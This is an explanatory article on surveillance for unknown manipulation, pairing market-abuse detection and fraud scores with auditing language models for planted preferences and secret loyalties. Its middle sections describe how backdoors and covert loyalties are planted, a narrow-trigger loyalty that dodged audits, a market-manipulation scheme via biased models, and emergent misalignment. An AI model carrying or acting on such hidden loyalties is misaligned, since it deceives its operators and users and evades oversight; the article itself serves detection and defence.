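# Surveillance for unknown manipulation in financial markets and deployed AI models

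## Market manipulation, planted preferences and those who watch for them

Market surveillance is the examination of orders, trades and related records for signs that someone has manipulated a price or traded on information that other people lack. Brokers, exchanges and regulators look for both known practices and ones that nobody has yet described. More recently, developers and auditors of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have taken on the similar task of checking whether somebody has covertly given a model a preference for a particular person, company or state. Financial surveillance is much older, so it has a longer record of alarms, missed cases and costs.

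### Market abuse and who polices it

In Britain and the European Union, market abuse is the legal term for insider dealing, the unlawful disclosure of inside information and market manipulation. *General Provisions*, the opening section of the UK Market Abuse Regulation, groups them this way. Britain carried the regulation over from EU law at the end of 2020. Insider dealing means trading on precise, non-public information that would probably move the price if it were made public. Front-running means trading by a broker ahead of a customer's order that the broker knows is about to move the price. *Front-running*, a glossary entry from the energy-price publisher OPIS, gives the example of a broker who buys 10 contracts of December crude oil just before carrying out a customer's order for 500. UK law counts a client's pending order as inside information for the people who execute it, so front-running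 can be a form of insider dealing there.

Other practices work by sending false signals. An exchange's order book lists the prices and quantities of current offers to buy and sell, and traders read it for signs of demand. Spoofing is placing an order while intending to cancel it before anyone can trade against it. The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, as cited in Charles River Associates' *Primer on futures markets and spoofing allegations*, defines it similarly. Layering is spoofing with several orders on one side of the book to trade on better terms on the other. A trader with shares to sell might enter several large buy orders just below the best price, wait for others to mistake them for real demand and raise their bids, sell to those bidders, and then cancel the buy orders.

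*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/522* (2016), which lists indicators of manipulation, treats layering and spoofing as a single practice. It also describes marking the close, which is buying or selling at the end of the trading session to raise, lower or hold the closing price. A fairly small trade at that moment can pay well because other contracts use the closing price to determine payments.

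Very little of this is visible from a trade alone. Honest traders often cancel orders, and many buy near the close. The Commission therefore warns that its examples are not manipulation in themselves, and that a trader may be able to show legitimate reasons for conduct that fits one of them. A surveillance system can identify trading worth investigating, but someone with more evidence has to decide whether it was manipulation.

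Forensic accountants examine a company's accounts, invoices and payments for misstatement or fraud, trace where money went, and prepare their findings so that a court can use them. They usually start after someone has become suspicious, but some of their methods, such as comparing a company's financial ratios with its own past ratios, can also be used to screen thousands of companies at once.

Trading firms, exchanges and the regulator all watch markets for manipulation. A trading firm knows its own customers and staff, an exchange sees every order on its own venue, and the regulator, in the UK the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), can combine records from many firms and venues. UK law requires trading firms and exchanges to run systems that detect suspicious orders and trades. A firm with a reasonable suspicion must send the FCA a suspicious transaction and order report (STOR) without delay.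 According to its *Market abuse* page, the FCA also runs its own surveillance on transaction reports, order-book data and the figures that firms submit for benchmarks.

In the United States, FINRA, an industry body with regulatory powers, does much of the supervision of brokers, including checking their surveillance for manipulation. Sidley's *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists FINRA's finding that some firms' surveillance could not detect spoofing, layering or wash trades (trades in which ownership does not really change hands).

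### Language models and who watches them

A language model produces text by repeatedly computing which word, or fragment of a word, is likely to come next. The computation depends on numbers called weights, often many billions of them, which are set by training. In pre-training, the model is trained to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it from the public web. Fine-tuning then adjusts the weights on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, for instance until the model answers questions politely instead of continuing them. A model is deployed once people outside the development team use it, whether in a chatbot or inside another company's software. A deployed model usually also has a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the developer or a business customer places before each conversation and that users normally can't see. A new system prompt changes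 the model's behaviour immediately, without changing the weights.

Tampering with an AI model's training data is hard to see by inspection, because the effect ends up in the model's learned behaviour and no line of code records it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on covert modification of AI systems, contrasts this with conventional software, which follows instructions that a programmer wrote. A security tool can flag changes to those instructions.

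The developer sees the most, including the training data, the weights and, within the limits of its privacy promises, the conversations. Outside evaluators, who may be companies, non-profits or government institutes, test models through whatever access the developer grants or by downloading public weights. Customers see the answers to their own questions and may notice when those change. Banerjee and Aarne mention that OpenAI and Anthropic have built internal tests for political bias, and they cite a US government evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They also find that nobody has yet mapped the threat of covert modification, or set out security levels against it, in the way others have begun to do for the theft of model weights.

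### Planted preferences and secret loyalties

A planted preference is a tendency to favour some party or outcome that someone covertly put into a model. It is a secret loyalty if it serves a specific actor and nobody has disclosed it to the model's operators, auditors or users. That definition follows *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a research agenda by Kwon and colleagues (2026). Research papers call the actor the principal, though "beneficiary" is plainer. Concealment is essential to the definition. If a developer writes a loyalty into the public document describing how its model should behave, anyone can object to it, and Kwon and colleagues think governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with such cases.

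The definition also requires intent. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, an essay on AI systems with hidden goals, separates the origin of a motive (an attacker inserted it, or it arose by accident in training) from its content (whether it is a loyalty to someone in particular). *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* recounts an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models on insecure computer code. The data contained nothing about values, but the models began endorsing violence and the enslavement of humans. This effect, called emergent misalignment, has no beneficiary. An accidental tendency can also look just like a loyalty, so a model's answers alone don't show whether anyone planted it. For example, xAI's Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some political questions, which the company described as unintended.

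Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises two dimensions that Kwon and colleagues use to classify secret loyalties. Activation breadth describes when the model acts on the loyalty. A narrow loyalty needs one trigger that the attacker fixed beforehand, while a broad one has the model assess each situation for a chance to help the party it is loyal to. Action-space breadth describes what the model then does, from a single pre-set action to whatever it judges most useful. A coding model that inserts one particular flaw when it meets a secret phrase is narrow on both dimensions. A policy assistant that shades its advice towards a foreign government whenever it finds an opportunity, by whatever means suit the case, is broad on both. A loyalty can also be broad on one dimension and narrow on the other, as in a shopping assistant that recommends the same manufacturer in every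 conversation about a purchase.

The coding model in that example has a fixed-trigger backdoor, meaning that its attacker chose in advance when it would act and what it would do. An attacker who plants a broad loyalty chooses only whom the model serves, and the model works out when and how to act. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built something in between. Their models encouraged users towards extreme acts that would favour one politician, but only if the user already showed extreme views pointing that way, and otherwise behaved as ordinary assistants. The trigger is a kind of situation that users can express in countless different words, so there is no fixed phrase to find. Banerjee and Aarne add that whether a model has a backdoor or a full loyalty may depend more on its ability than on the attacker's method, since the same tampering could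 produce a crude trigger in a weak model and a strategic ally in a strong one. In mid-2026 they judged that models could not yet scheme on an attacker's behalf but might be able to before long.

Broader biases are not always harder to detect. Banerjee and Aarne point out that a bias that shows in every conversation is fairly easy to find, because a tester need only ask about sensitive topics repeatedly. A backdoor can stay inactive throughout the test. The worst case in their ranking is a model that is always loyal but chooses when to act on that loyalty. Kwon and colleagues think defenders can make use of the fact that a loyalty has a specific beneficiary. Defenders can list the actors with the means and motive to plant one, whereas they could not list every string of characters that might serve as a trigger.

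A planted preference can enter wherever someone can influence what a model learns or reads. That includes public text that ends up in pre-training, fine-tuning data (which mostly requires inside access), a substituted set of weights, and the system prompt. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely to try this, and insiders, including company executives, moderately likely. They doubt that financial criminals would, though they describe how one could manipulate a market through AI models. The attacker would buy certain securities, then bias the models that investment firms consult in favour of those securities. Banerjee and Aarne think the models' influence on actual trades is too unpredictable, and regulators too alert to odd trading, for the scheme to be worthwhile.

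### Three kinds of unknown

"Unknown manipulation" can mean a new instance of a known pattern. Surveillance teams know what layering looks like, but not which account is doing it today. They can search for it with a written rule that flags large orders on one side of the book, followed by a trade on the other side and quick cancellation of the large orders. Checking a new model for slanted answers on a standard list of political topics is the same kind of work.

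Watchers may not know the pattern they are looking for. The European Commission calls its own list of practices non-exhaustive and tells firms and regulators to also take account of "other unspecified circumstances". Nobody can write a rule for those directly, so watchers usually describe normal behaviour and look for departures from it, which also turns up much that is odd but harmless. Rules can also miss known practices that run faster or slower than the rules assume. An amendment of April 2026, in the Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026), would let watchers assess the indicators over periods longer or shorter than a trading day, particularly for thinly traded instruments and algorithmic trading. For a model, the equivalent of an unknown pattern is an activation condition, or a way of helping, that no tester has thought of.

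Sometimes the conduct is visible but the beneficiary is unknown. The Commission's list includes "concealing ownership", in which colluding parties hold an asset in their own names, so the disclosures are misleading about who really owns it. An auditor of a model may likewise notice strange answers without seeing whom they help, or may not know which of many plausible actors to test for. Lamerton and Roger tested these kinds of ignorance separately in their experiment. Some of their simulated auditors knew the activation condition but not the beneficiary, others knew the beneficiary but not the condition, and only auditors who knew the beneficiary found anything.

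### The vocabulary of detection

An alert is an automatic flag that an event or pattern needs review. Many alerts go off when behaviour departs from a baseline, which is a record or model of what is normal. In a market, the baseline might be the share of orders that traders in a given stock usually cancel. For a language model, it might be the model's answers before its last update, or its answers to the same question with a different politician's name. Somebody has to choose how large a departure triggers the alert, and a lower threshold catches more manipulation but also causes more false alarms.

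Suppose that a team monitors 1,000 accounts, that 100 of them are manipulating prices, and that the alert flags 125. The numbers are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Innocent | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all accounts that are bad, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. The detection rate is the share of bad accounts that the alert flags, 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent accounts that it flags, 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are bad, 80 of 125, or 64%. People often mistake the false-positive rate for the share of alerts that are false, which in this example is 45 of 125, or 36%. Precision also depends on the base rate, and falls steeply when manipulation is rare, even if the detection and false-positive rates stay the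 same.

Real teams never see the whole table. They review only the flagged accounts, so they can calculate precision, at least where the reviews reach a clear answer. The 20 manipulators they missed remain unnoticed among 855 innocent accounts, so teams need another source for the detection rate and the base rate.

Detection rates and precision also depend on what counts as a case, which could be an account, a day's trading, a conversation or an entire model. Lamerton and Roger's detection rate is the share of audit conversations in which the auditor gets the model to admit its loyalty or sees the loyalty in action. Their precision figure is for a different tool, which reads training data, and measures the share of the most suspicious-looking examples that came from the poisoned set. A rate per conversation can understate or overstate the chance that a whole audit exposes a loyalty. If each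 conversation had an independent 10% chance of exposing it, 30 conversations would do so about 96% of the time, but 30 conversations that never touch the activation condition would reveal no more than one. The chance of a false alarm also grows with repeated tries.

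## The arithmetic of rare events and false alarms

In the example of 1,000 accounts, one account in ten was manipulative and nearly two thirds of the alerts were right. Few surveillance teams face a base rate near 10%. When bad cases are much rarer, nearly all alerts are false, even from a very good detector.

### Precision when bad cases are rare

Write b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-positive rate. Of all cases, a share b × d are bad and flagged, while a share (1 − b) × f are innocent and flagged. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

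precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

This is Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given evidence. It is easier to use with odds. The odds that a flagged case is bad equal the odds before the flag multiplied by d/f, called the likelihood ratio. In the accounts example the ratio was 80% over 5%, or 16, which turned odds of 1 to 9 into 16 to 9.

A hypothetical chatbot holds 10 million conversations a day, and a planted preference affects one in a million of them. An alert catches 70% of the affected conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Each day it flags seven of the ten affected conversations, along with about 10,000 unaffected ones. Precision is 0.07%, or one real case in roughly 1,430 alerts. The alert's likelihood ratio is 700, far better than the 16 in the accounts example, but precision is still low because so few conversations are affected.

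A higher detection rate would barely help, since catching all ten affected conversations would raise precision only to 0.1%. To reach 10% precision with seven true alerts, the system could produce at most 63 false ones. That would require a false-positive rate of about 6 per million, some 160 times lower than before.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson described this problem in computer security. He imagined a small computer network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records. The base rate is 2 in 100,000 records. With perfect detection, two thirds of alarms would be real if the false-positive rate were 1 in 100,000, but only about 2% if it were 1 in 1,000. One person might have time to check the resulting 100 false alarms a day, but Axelsson thought that at that rate nobody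 would care when the alarm went off. He had no experiments on security staff, but studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested to him that most people lose faith in a device well before half its alarms are false.

He then compared this requirement with published tests of real detectors. Several had false-positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high. The detectors that looked for anything unusual did worst. Some that looked for known attacks came close to meeting the requirement, but their detection rates fell sharply on new attacks. This is a problem for finding unknown manipulation, because the method that can find new patterns also raises the most false alarms. Two decades later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning detectors still had a false-positive rate of around 1 in 100, with rare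 exceptions at 1 in 1,000.

### Pooling alerts from one model

Intrusions on a network may be unrelated, but the chatbot's conversations all come from one model. If someone has tampered with its weights, every conversation runs on the tampered version, so the developer could learn something from the total number of alerts without knowing which are real.

Suppose that the developer knows exactly how many alerts a clean model would produce. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, that is 10,000 a day. Chance makes the daily count vary, with a standard deviation (the typical size of the variation) of about 100. The planted preference adds seven alerts a day, which nobody would notice in a day's figures. Over T days, though, the excess grows in proportion to T and the random variation only in proportion to its square root. The excess reaches three standard deviations, a level that a clean model would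 exceed on a given date about once in 740 times, when

7 × T = 3 × 100 × √T

which gives about 1,840 days, or five years. At 6.3 false positives per million the clean count is 63 a day with a standard deviation of about 8, and the wait is 12 days.

| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | Precision | Days to a three-standard-deviation excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 per million | 10,000 | 0.07% | 1,840 |
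| 100 per million | 1,000 | 0.7% | 184 |
| 6.3 per million | 63 | 10% | 12 |
| 1 per million | 10 | 41% | 2 |

The time needed to detect a preference is roughly proportional to the false-positive rate and inversely proportional to the square of the base rate. Compared with a preference that affected one conversation in a million, one that affected one in 100,000 would be detected a hundred times sooner, and one that affected one in 10 million would take a hundred times longer. At the highest false-positive rate in the table, the one-in-100,000 preference would still be detected after about 18 days. An attacker who wants to influence a single official may need only a handful of conversations a year, and pooling is almost useless for detecting that.

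These waiting times are also optimistic, because on the day the expected excess reaches three standard deviations, the actual excess has only an even chance of being that large. To have an 84% chance, the developer would have to wait until the expected excess reached four standard deviations, which takes 3,270 days at the 0.1% rate and 21 days at the 6.3-per-million rate. The calculation also treats conversations as independent. If false alerts tend to come in groups of five, because the same user keeps making the same odd request, the variance and the wait are both five times larger.

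The assumption most likely to fail is that the developer knows the clean rate exactly. Estimating it from an equally long clean period would double the wait. Worse, the clean rate changes as users, topics and the model change. A drift from 0.1% to 0.1001% adds ten alerts a day, more than the planted preference does, and waiting longer makes the mistaken conclusion look more certain. At a clean rate of 6.3 per million, the preference raises the alert count by 11%, so a drift would have to be much larger in relative terms to hide or imitate it.

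Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) address part of this difficulty in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*. Their method monitors a deployed prediction model for a rise in serious errors before anyone can check its predictions. A second model flags the predictions that are probably bad, and the monitor tracks the share flagged. Because the baseline rate is itself an estimate, the alarm goes off only if a cautious low estimate of the current rate exceeds a cautious high estimate of the baseline, plus a tolerance. This limits false alarms as long as wrong flags are no more common in use than they were in the calibration data. In tests on four datasets, they chose settings that kept wrong flags below 20% of all flags in calibration. In simulated use, the figure was almost always below 25%, though it sometimes reached 40%. A monitor can still detect a large rise in errors with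 that many wrong flags, but they would hide an excess of seven alerts in 10,000.

### When an alert is worth reviewing

Low precision does not by itself make an alert useless. Let p be the probability that a flagged case is bad, L the loss that a review would avert if it is, and c the cost of the review. The review is worthwhile on average if

p × L > c

If each review costs £20, the chatbot alert at 0.07% precision pays for itself when each real case found prevents a loss, L, of more than about £28,600. At 10% precision, L only has to exceed £200. L is the loss that the review can still prevent, which may be far less than the harm done if, for instance, the trade has already settled or the user has already acted on the advice. L can also be far more than the harm in the flagged case, because reviewers would learn from the first confirmed conversation that someone had tampered with the model,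 and this might protect millions of other users. The fiftieth confirmed conversation would add little.

Most alerts rest on a score, and the same rule determines where to set the threshold. Each score has its own likelihood ratio: how much more often bad cases get that score than innocent ones do. A case merits review if this ratio exceeds

((1 − b) / b) × (c / (L − c))

so the bar rises as bad cases become rarer or reviews dearer, and falls as the stakes grow. The p in the rule belongs to the individual case. A team that looks only at the average precision of all its alerts will set the threshold too low, because the strong alerts make the average look good while the weakest ones cost more than they are worth. For accounting-fraud scores, researchers have measured the costs on both sides.

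The rule assumes that a team can always pay for another review, but in practice the number of reviewers is fixed. They should start with the cases that offer the largest expected benefit per hour and stop when their hours run out. If 20 reviewers can each handle 50 of the chatbot's alerts a day, they can review 1,000 of about 10,000. If they choose those alerts at random, they will see 0.7 real cases a day on average, and the effective detection rate will fall from 70% to 7%.

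Even so, reviewers who recognised every real case they saw would probably find one within a few days, compared with five years for counting alerts, because reading a conversation gives much more information than the flag alone. But reviewers make mistakes too. If they recognise 90% of real cases and misjudge 1% of innocent ones, their 1,000 reviews produce about 0.6 correct findings a day and 10 wrong ones. This raises precision from 0.07% to 6%, so the findings still need a more careful review. Another option is to wait for further signals before acting against a user. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* studies such policies, since acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector pointless.

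### Many alerts at once

Surveillance systems usually run more than one alert. Suppose that the chatbot's developer adds 199 more, one for each politician, company or country that someone might want to favour, and that each of the 200 alerts wrongly flags 0.1% of conversations. If their errors are independent, an innocent conversation has a 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or 18%, chance of being flagged at least once, which amounts to 1.8 million conversations a day. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) describes the same effect in watchlists and fraud screening, where comparing more attributes leads more innocent people to match several of them by chance, and even very rare coincidences are bound to occur in a population of millions.

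The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the tolerated false-positive rate by the number of tests. It works however the tests are related. To keep the overall rate at 0.1%, each of the 200 alerts could wrongly flag only 5 in every million innocent conversations. Such a strict threshold also catches fewer affected conversations. If scores for innocent and affected conversations follow bell curves of the same width, each alert's detection rate would fall from 70% to about 21%. An auditor who can narrow the list of possible beneficiaries before testing can therefore run fewer tests and keep a considerably higher detection rate.

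A milder approach limits the expected share of false alerts among all alerts, called the false discovery rate. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this using p-values, which measure how often innocent behaviour would produce a result at least as extreme. With 200 tests and a tolerated share of 10%, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.1/200, the next with twice that, the next with three times that, and so on. It then flags every test up to the last one that passes. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of related ones. The procedure is better suited to listing suspects for further investigation, where a few wrong names are tolerable, than to making public accusations.

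### Repeated looks at the same data

Checking one running total repeatedly also amounts to running many tests. The total wanders by chance, and someone who looks often enough will catch it at an extreme. If a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm at a single look, ten evenly spaced looks raise the chance to about 19%. The increase is smaller than for ten separate tests because each look shares most of its data with the one before. But the chance keeps rising with more looks, and a team that kept checking the chatbot's alert count against a fixed limit of three standard deviations would be certain to get a false alarm eventually.

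Scientists make this mistake too. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-known study of "power posing" whose lead author later disavowed its conclusion. Her team tested about 25 people, checked for an effect, then added 10, 7 and 5 more, checking as they went. In a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

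A surveillance team has to act soon after something goes wrong, so it cannot promise to look at the data only once, as a researcher can. It needs a method designed for continuous watching, of which there are two main families.

### CUSUM and the average run length

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, is a form of change detection. It gives each new observation a score, the logarithm of how much more likely that observation would be after the change than before it. The scores are negative on average while nothing has changed and positive afterwards. CUSUM keeps a running total W, which it never allows to fall below zero:

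W today = the larger of 0 and (W yesterday + today's score)

The alarm goes off when W reaches a threshold. W cannot fall below zero, so a long quiet period cannot build up a negative total that later evidence would have to offset.

The chatbot with 6.3 false positives per million averages 63 alerts a day before the change and 70 after it. If the alerts behave like independent rare events, each day's score is 0.105 times the number of alerts, minus 7. A day with 63 alerts lowers the total by 0.36, a day with 70 raises it by 0.38, and a day with 80 raises it by 1.43. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives a simpler version for measurements in standard deviations, which subtracts half the shift that the chart should detect. Subtracting 0.5 is common and works best for a shift of one standard deviation. Subtracting less suits smaller shifts but makes the chart slower to detect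 large ones.

*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) shows how sensitive CUSUM can be. In one example, the average of a noisy data series rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 observations, a change that is invisible on a plot. CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detects the change 60 observations later, but with a threshold of 1 it would raise a false alarm at observation 112.

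The usual way to choose the threshold is by the average run length, which is the average time until a false alarm if nothing ever changes. A threshold equal to the natural logarithm of A ensures an average run length of at least A. When false alarms are very rare, the average delay before a real change triggers the alarm is approximately

delay ≈ ln(A) / D

where D is the average score after the change, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Xie and colleagues report that no method with the same average run length can do noticeably better in that limit. For the chatbot, D is 0.375 a day. If the developer accepts one false alarm per 1,000 days, ln(A) is 6.9 and the delay about 18 days. Stretching the interval to 10,000 days adds only about six days to the delay. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, however, D is only about 0.0024, and the threshold of 6.9 would mean a delay of roughly seven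 years. CUSUM makes it safe to look every day, but it cannot make up for a poor alert.

A rule can have a long average run length and still be likely to raise a false alarm early, though. For example, a rule that has an even chance of raising a false alarm on the first day and otherwise stays silent for 2,000 days has an average run length of about 1,000 days. CUSUM in this form also requires the user to know how the data behave both before and after the change, but when the manipulation is unknown, the user by definition doesn't know how the data behave after it.

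### Betting against the claim that nothing is wrong

The other family of methods treats a test as a gamble. The claim under test, called the null hypothesis, might be that a model recommends two equally good brands equally often. A sceptic starts with £1 and bets against this claim at odds that would be fair if it were true. Her wealth goes up or down after each of the model's answers, and she stakes all of it on the next one. No betting strategy can be expected to make money if the null hypothesis is true, so if she becomes rich, that is evidence against it.

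Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939, makes this exact. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability that her wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. She then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20, and at most a 0.1% chance of ever reaching £1,000, however often she looks and however long she plays. To see why, suppose she stops as soon as she has £20. Since the game is fair or worse, her expected wealth when she stops cannot exceed the £1 she began with. If she reached £20 more than 5% of the time, those occasions alone would bring her expected wealth above £1.

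Suppose the sceptic suspects that the model will recommend brand A 60% of the time. She can place a bet that multiplies her wealth by 1.2 (60% over 50%) when the model picks A and by 0.8 (40% over 50%) when it picks B. If the model is unbiased, these multipliers average 1. If she is right about the 60%, her wealth grows by about 2% per question in the long run and reaches £20 after roughly 150 questions, or £1,000 after about 340. The multipliers are again likelihood ratios, and Ramdas and colleagues explain that such bets maximise the expected growth in the logarithm of wealth when the alternative is known.

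When she doesn't know whom the model favours, she can spread her money over several possibilities or adjust her bets according to the answers so far. If she has 200 rival suspicions that she can test on the same answers, she might put half a penny on each. If only one of them is right, that half-penny has to grow to £20 on its own, which would take about 410 questions instead of 150. That is less than three times as many questions, even with 200 suspicions to test. This amounts to averaging the results of 200 bets, which Ramdas and colleagues note is valid even if they all use the same data, provided that she fixes the shares in advance. She should never stake everything on one outcome, because if she lost it all she could not respond to later evidence.

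*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea directly to language models, testing for changes in their behaviour. The guarantee applies only while the null hypothesis is true. If brand A has become the better product, the sceptic will get rich even though nobody has tampered with anything.

A wealth process can also be slow to detect a late change. After 500 answers from an unbiased model, the sceptic in the example would typically have lost nearly all her money. If the model then started to favour brand A, she would need another 500 or so answers to get back to £1. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a new bettor at every step and adding up the bettors' wealth. If the alarm is set to go off when the sum reaches 1,000, the average run length is at least 1,000 steps, and the user doesn't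 need to know the exact distribution of the data. They tested the method on the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team, looking for a change from an average margin of −1 or worse to one better than +1. They assumed only that no game would end with a margin of more than 80 points. The method raised its alarm in the 2014–15 season, the team's first after LeBron James returned.

This construction also rules out the alarm that goes off half the time on the first day. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, proved that for any e-detector the chance of a false alarm by time t is at most t divided by the threshold. With a threshold of 1,000 and daily data, the chance of a false alarm in the first 30 days is at most 3%. After 1,000 days the bound reaches 100% and gives no protection, and a false alarm may well be certain eventually. A developer who wants to test one release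 of a model once would therefore choose the plain wealth process, while one who expects to monitor a service indefinitely would choose CUSUM or an e-detector.

### When reporters cry wolf

This assumes that whoever sets the threshold also pays for the reviews. But under anti-money-laundering laws, banks decide what to report and government agencies have to investigate it. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2006), Előd Takáts built an economic model of what happens when the government fines banks for failing to report.

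The model has a bank, a government and one transaction, which may be money laundering. The bank can pay to monitor the transaction, in which case it gets an imperfect signal that is either high (suspicious) or low. It then decides whether to file a report, which also costs something. The government sees only whether there is a report and chooses how hard to investigate. If it proves laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank. Takáts bases this on five assumptions:

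- A report is too short to convey everything the bank knows.
- The government punishes missed reports but not needless ones.
- The bank can never be certain that a transaction is innocent.
- The bank has to both monitor and report, and both cost money.
- Nobody can later verify what the bank's signal was.

A bank that sees a low signal will still report if the expected fine exceeds the cost of filing. It is applying the cost rule above with the wrong quantities. It counts its own fine instead of the loss averted, and it leaves out the cost of the investigation because it does not pay it.

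Suppose, hypothetically, that 1% of transactions are laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. Then 8.3% of transactions with a high signal are laundering, compared with 0.11% of those with a low signal. Suppose also that the government uncovers 5% of unreported laundering, that monitoring a transaction costs the bank $10, and that a report costs $50. If the fine is below about $34,000, the bank does better not to monitor. Between $34,000 and $892,000, it monitors and reports only high signals, which is what the government wants. Above $892,000, it reports every transaction, so a reported transaction has a 1% chance of being laundering, which the government already knew.

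As fines rise from zero, successful prosecutions therefore first increase and then fall back to where they started. Takáts calls this an "Information Laffer curve", after the curve on which raising tax rates eventually reduces revenue. Society ends up worse off than with no fines, since banks still pay for monitoring and for reports that are useless to investigators. Cheaper reporting makes the problem worse because it lowers the fine at which banks start to report everything. More vigorous investigation also makes it worse, and Takáts concludes that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful and the government investigates harder. He also suggests charging banks a fee per report.

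Takáts's evidence comes from the United States between 1996 and 2004. Fines rose about sixfold from 1996 to 2001 and kept climbing. The yearly increase in banks' reports more than doubled, from about 20,000 in 1997–2000 to 45,000 in 2001–2004. Prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the amount of money laundered stayed roughly level. Officials also complained of "defensive filing". This evidence, which Takáts himself calls scattered, fits the model, but it consists of a few national trends with no comparison group, in a period when the attacks of September 2001 changed the priorities of both banks and prosecutors.

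Later studies disagree, even about the same country. In 2009 Italy adopted a risk-based approach, telling its banks to use their own judgement of risk instead of standard criteria, partly to reduce needless reports. *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) covers the years to 2012 and concludes that needless reports probably increased while missed cases decreased. But the missed cases could not be observed, and the decrease was inferred from the paper's own theoretical model. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compares changes in reporting at Italian banks inspected by the authorities with changes at other banks. Inspections led to more reports, and the increase was not confined to poor ones. Earlier research cited by dalla Pellegrina and colleagues found that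 the risk-based approach reduced over-reporting and improved the quality of reports in the Netherlands.

The findings of Gara and colleagues are consistent with Takáts's model, in which pressure also improves reporting until fines pass the upper limit. But the theory is hard to test because nobody can observe where that limit lies. His assumption about short reports matters most. If banks could credibly attach a probability to each report, investigators could start with the most probable cases, and extra low-probability reports would do little damage. A bank that fears a fine has a reason to exaggerate the probability, though, and it can do so freely if nobody can check its signal afterwards.

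## Fraud scores tested on known accounting cases

For most kinds of manipulation, detection and false-positive rates are guesses. Accounting fraud is a partial exception because many frauds eventually come to light, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) publishes Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Releases about the cases it pursues. Researchers can check whether a statistical test would have flagged those companies from the accounts they filed at the time.

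### The M-Score

A researcher builds a fraud score from two groups of companies, those that misstated their accounts and those not known to have done so. The researcher calculates the same financial ratios for every company and runs a regression to find the weights that best separate the groups. Anyone can then apply the resulting formula to a new set of accounts.

The best-known formula is the M-Score. Beneish (1999), in *The Detection of Earnings Manipulation*, chose variables that capture either the distortions that manipulation leaves in the accounts or the conditions that might tempt managers into it. According to Dechow, Ge and colleagues (2011), in *Predicting Material Accounting Misstatements*, he matched his manipulators to 2,332 other companies by industry and year. His earlier work had used 64 manipulators, 49 from SEC releases and 15 whose accounts the press had questioned. The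 formula is

M = −4.840 + 0.920 × receivables + 0.528 × gross margin + 0.404 × asset quality + 0.892 × sales growth + 0.115 × depreciation − 0.172 × overheads + 4.679 × accruals − 0.327 × leverage

Seven of the eight variables compare one year with the year before, so a value of 1 means no change. The eighth is accruals, the part of profit not yet received in cash, as a share of total assets. The table gives a worked example from the 2017 accounts of Kangmei Pharmaceutical, a Chinese company that committed accounting fraud from 2016 to 2018.

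| Variable | What a high value can mean | Weight | Kangmei | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receivables (days of sales not yet paid for) | Customers are paying more slowly, or some sales are fictitious | 0.920 | 1.986 | 1.827 |
| Gross margin (last year's over this year's) | Margins are shrinking, which gives managers a motive | 0.528 | 1.169 | 0.617 |
| Asset quality (share of assets outside current assets, property and equipment) | The company is recording expenses as assets | 0.404 | 1.285 | 0.519 |
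| Sales growth | Managers are under pressure to keep growth up | 0.892 | 0.812 | 0.724 |
| Depreciation rate (last year's over this year's) | The company is writing off equipment more slowly, which raises profit | 0.115 | 1.468 | 0.169 |
| Overheads relative to sales | Costs are growing faster than sales | −0.172 | 1.602 | −0.276 |
| Accruals to total assets | Profit is running ahead of cash | 4.679 | 0.108 | 0.505 |
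| Leverage (debts relative to assets) | The company is borrowing more | −0.327 | 1.087 | −0.355 |

The last column adds up to 3.73, and subtracting 4.84 gives a score of −1.11. This is above the cut-off of −1.78, so the M-Score flags Kangmei. A company with no accruals and no changes from the year before would score −2.48. Receivables account for 0.91 of the difference and accruals for 0.51, while the other six variables roughly cancel out.

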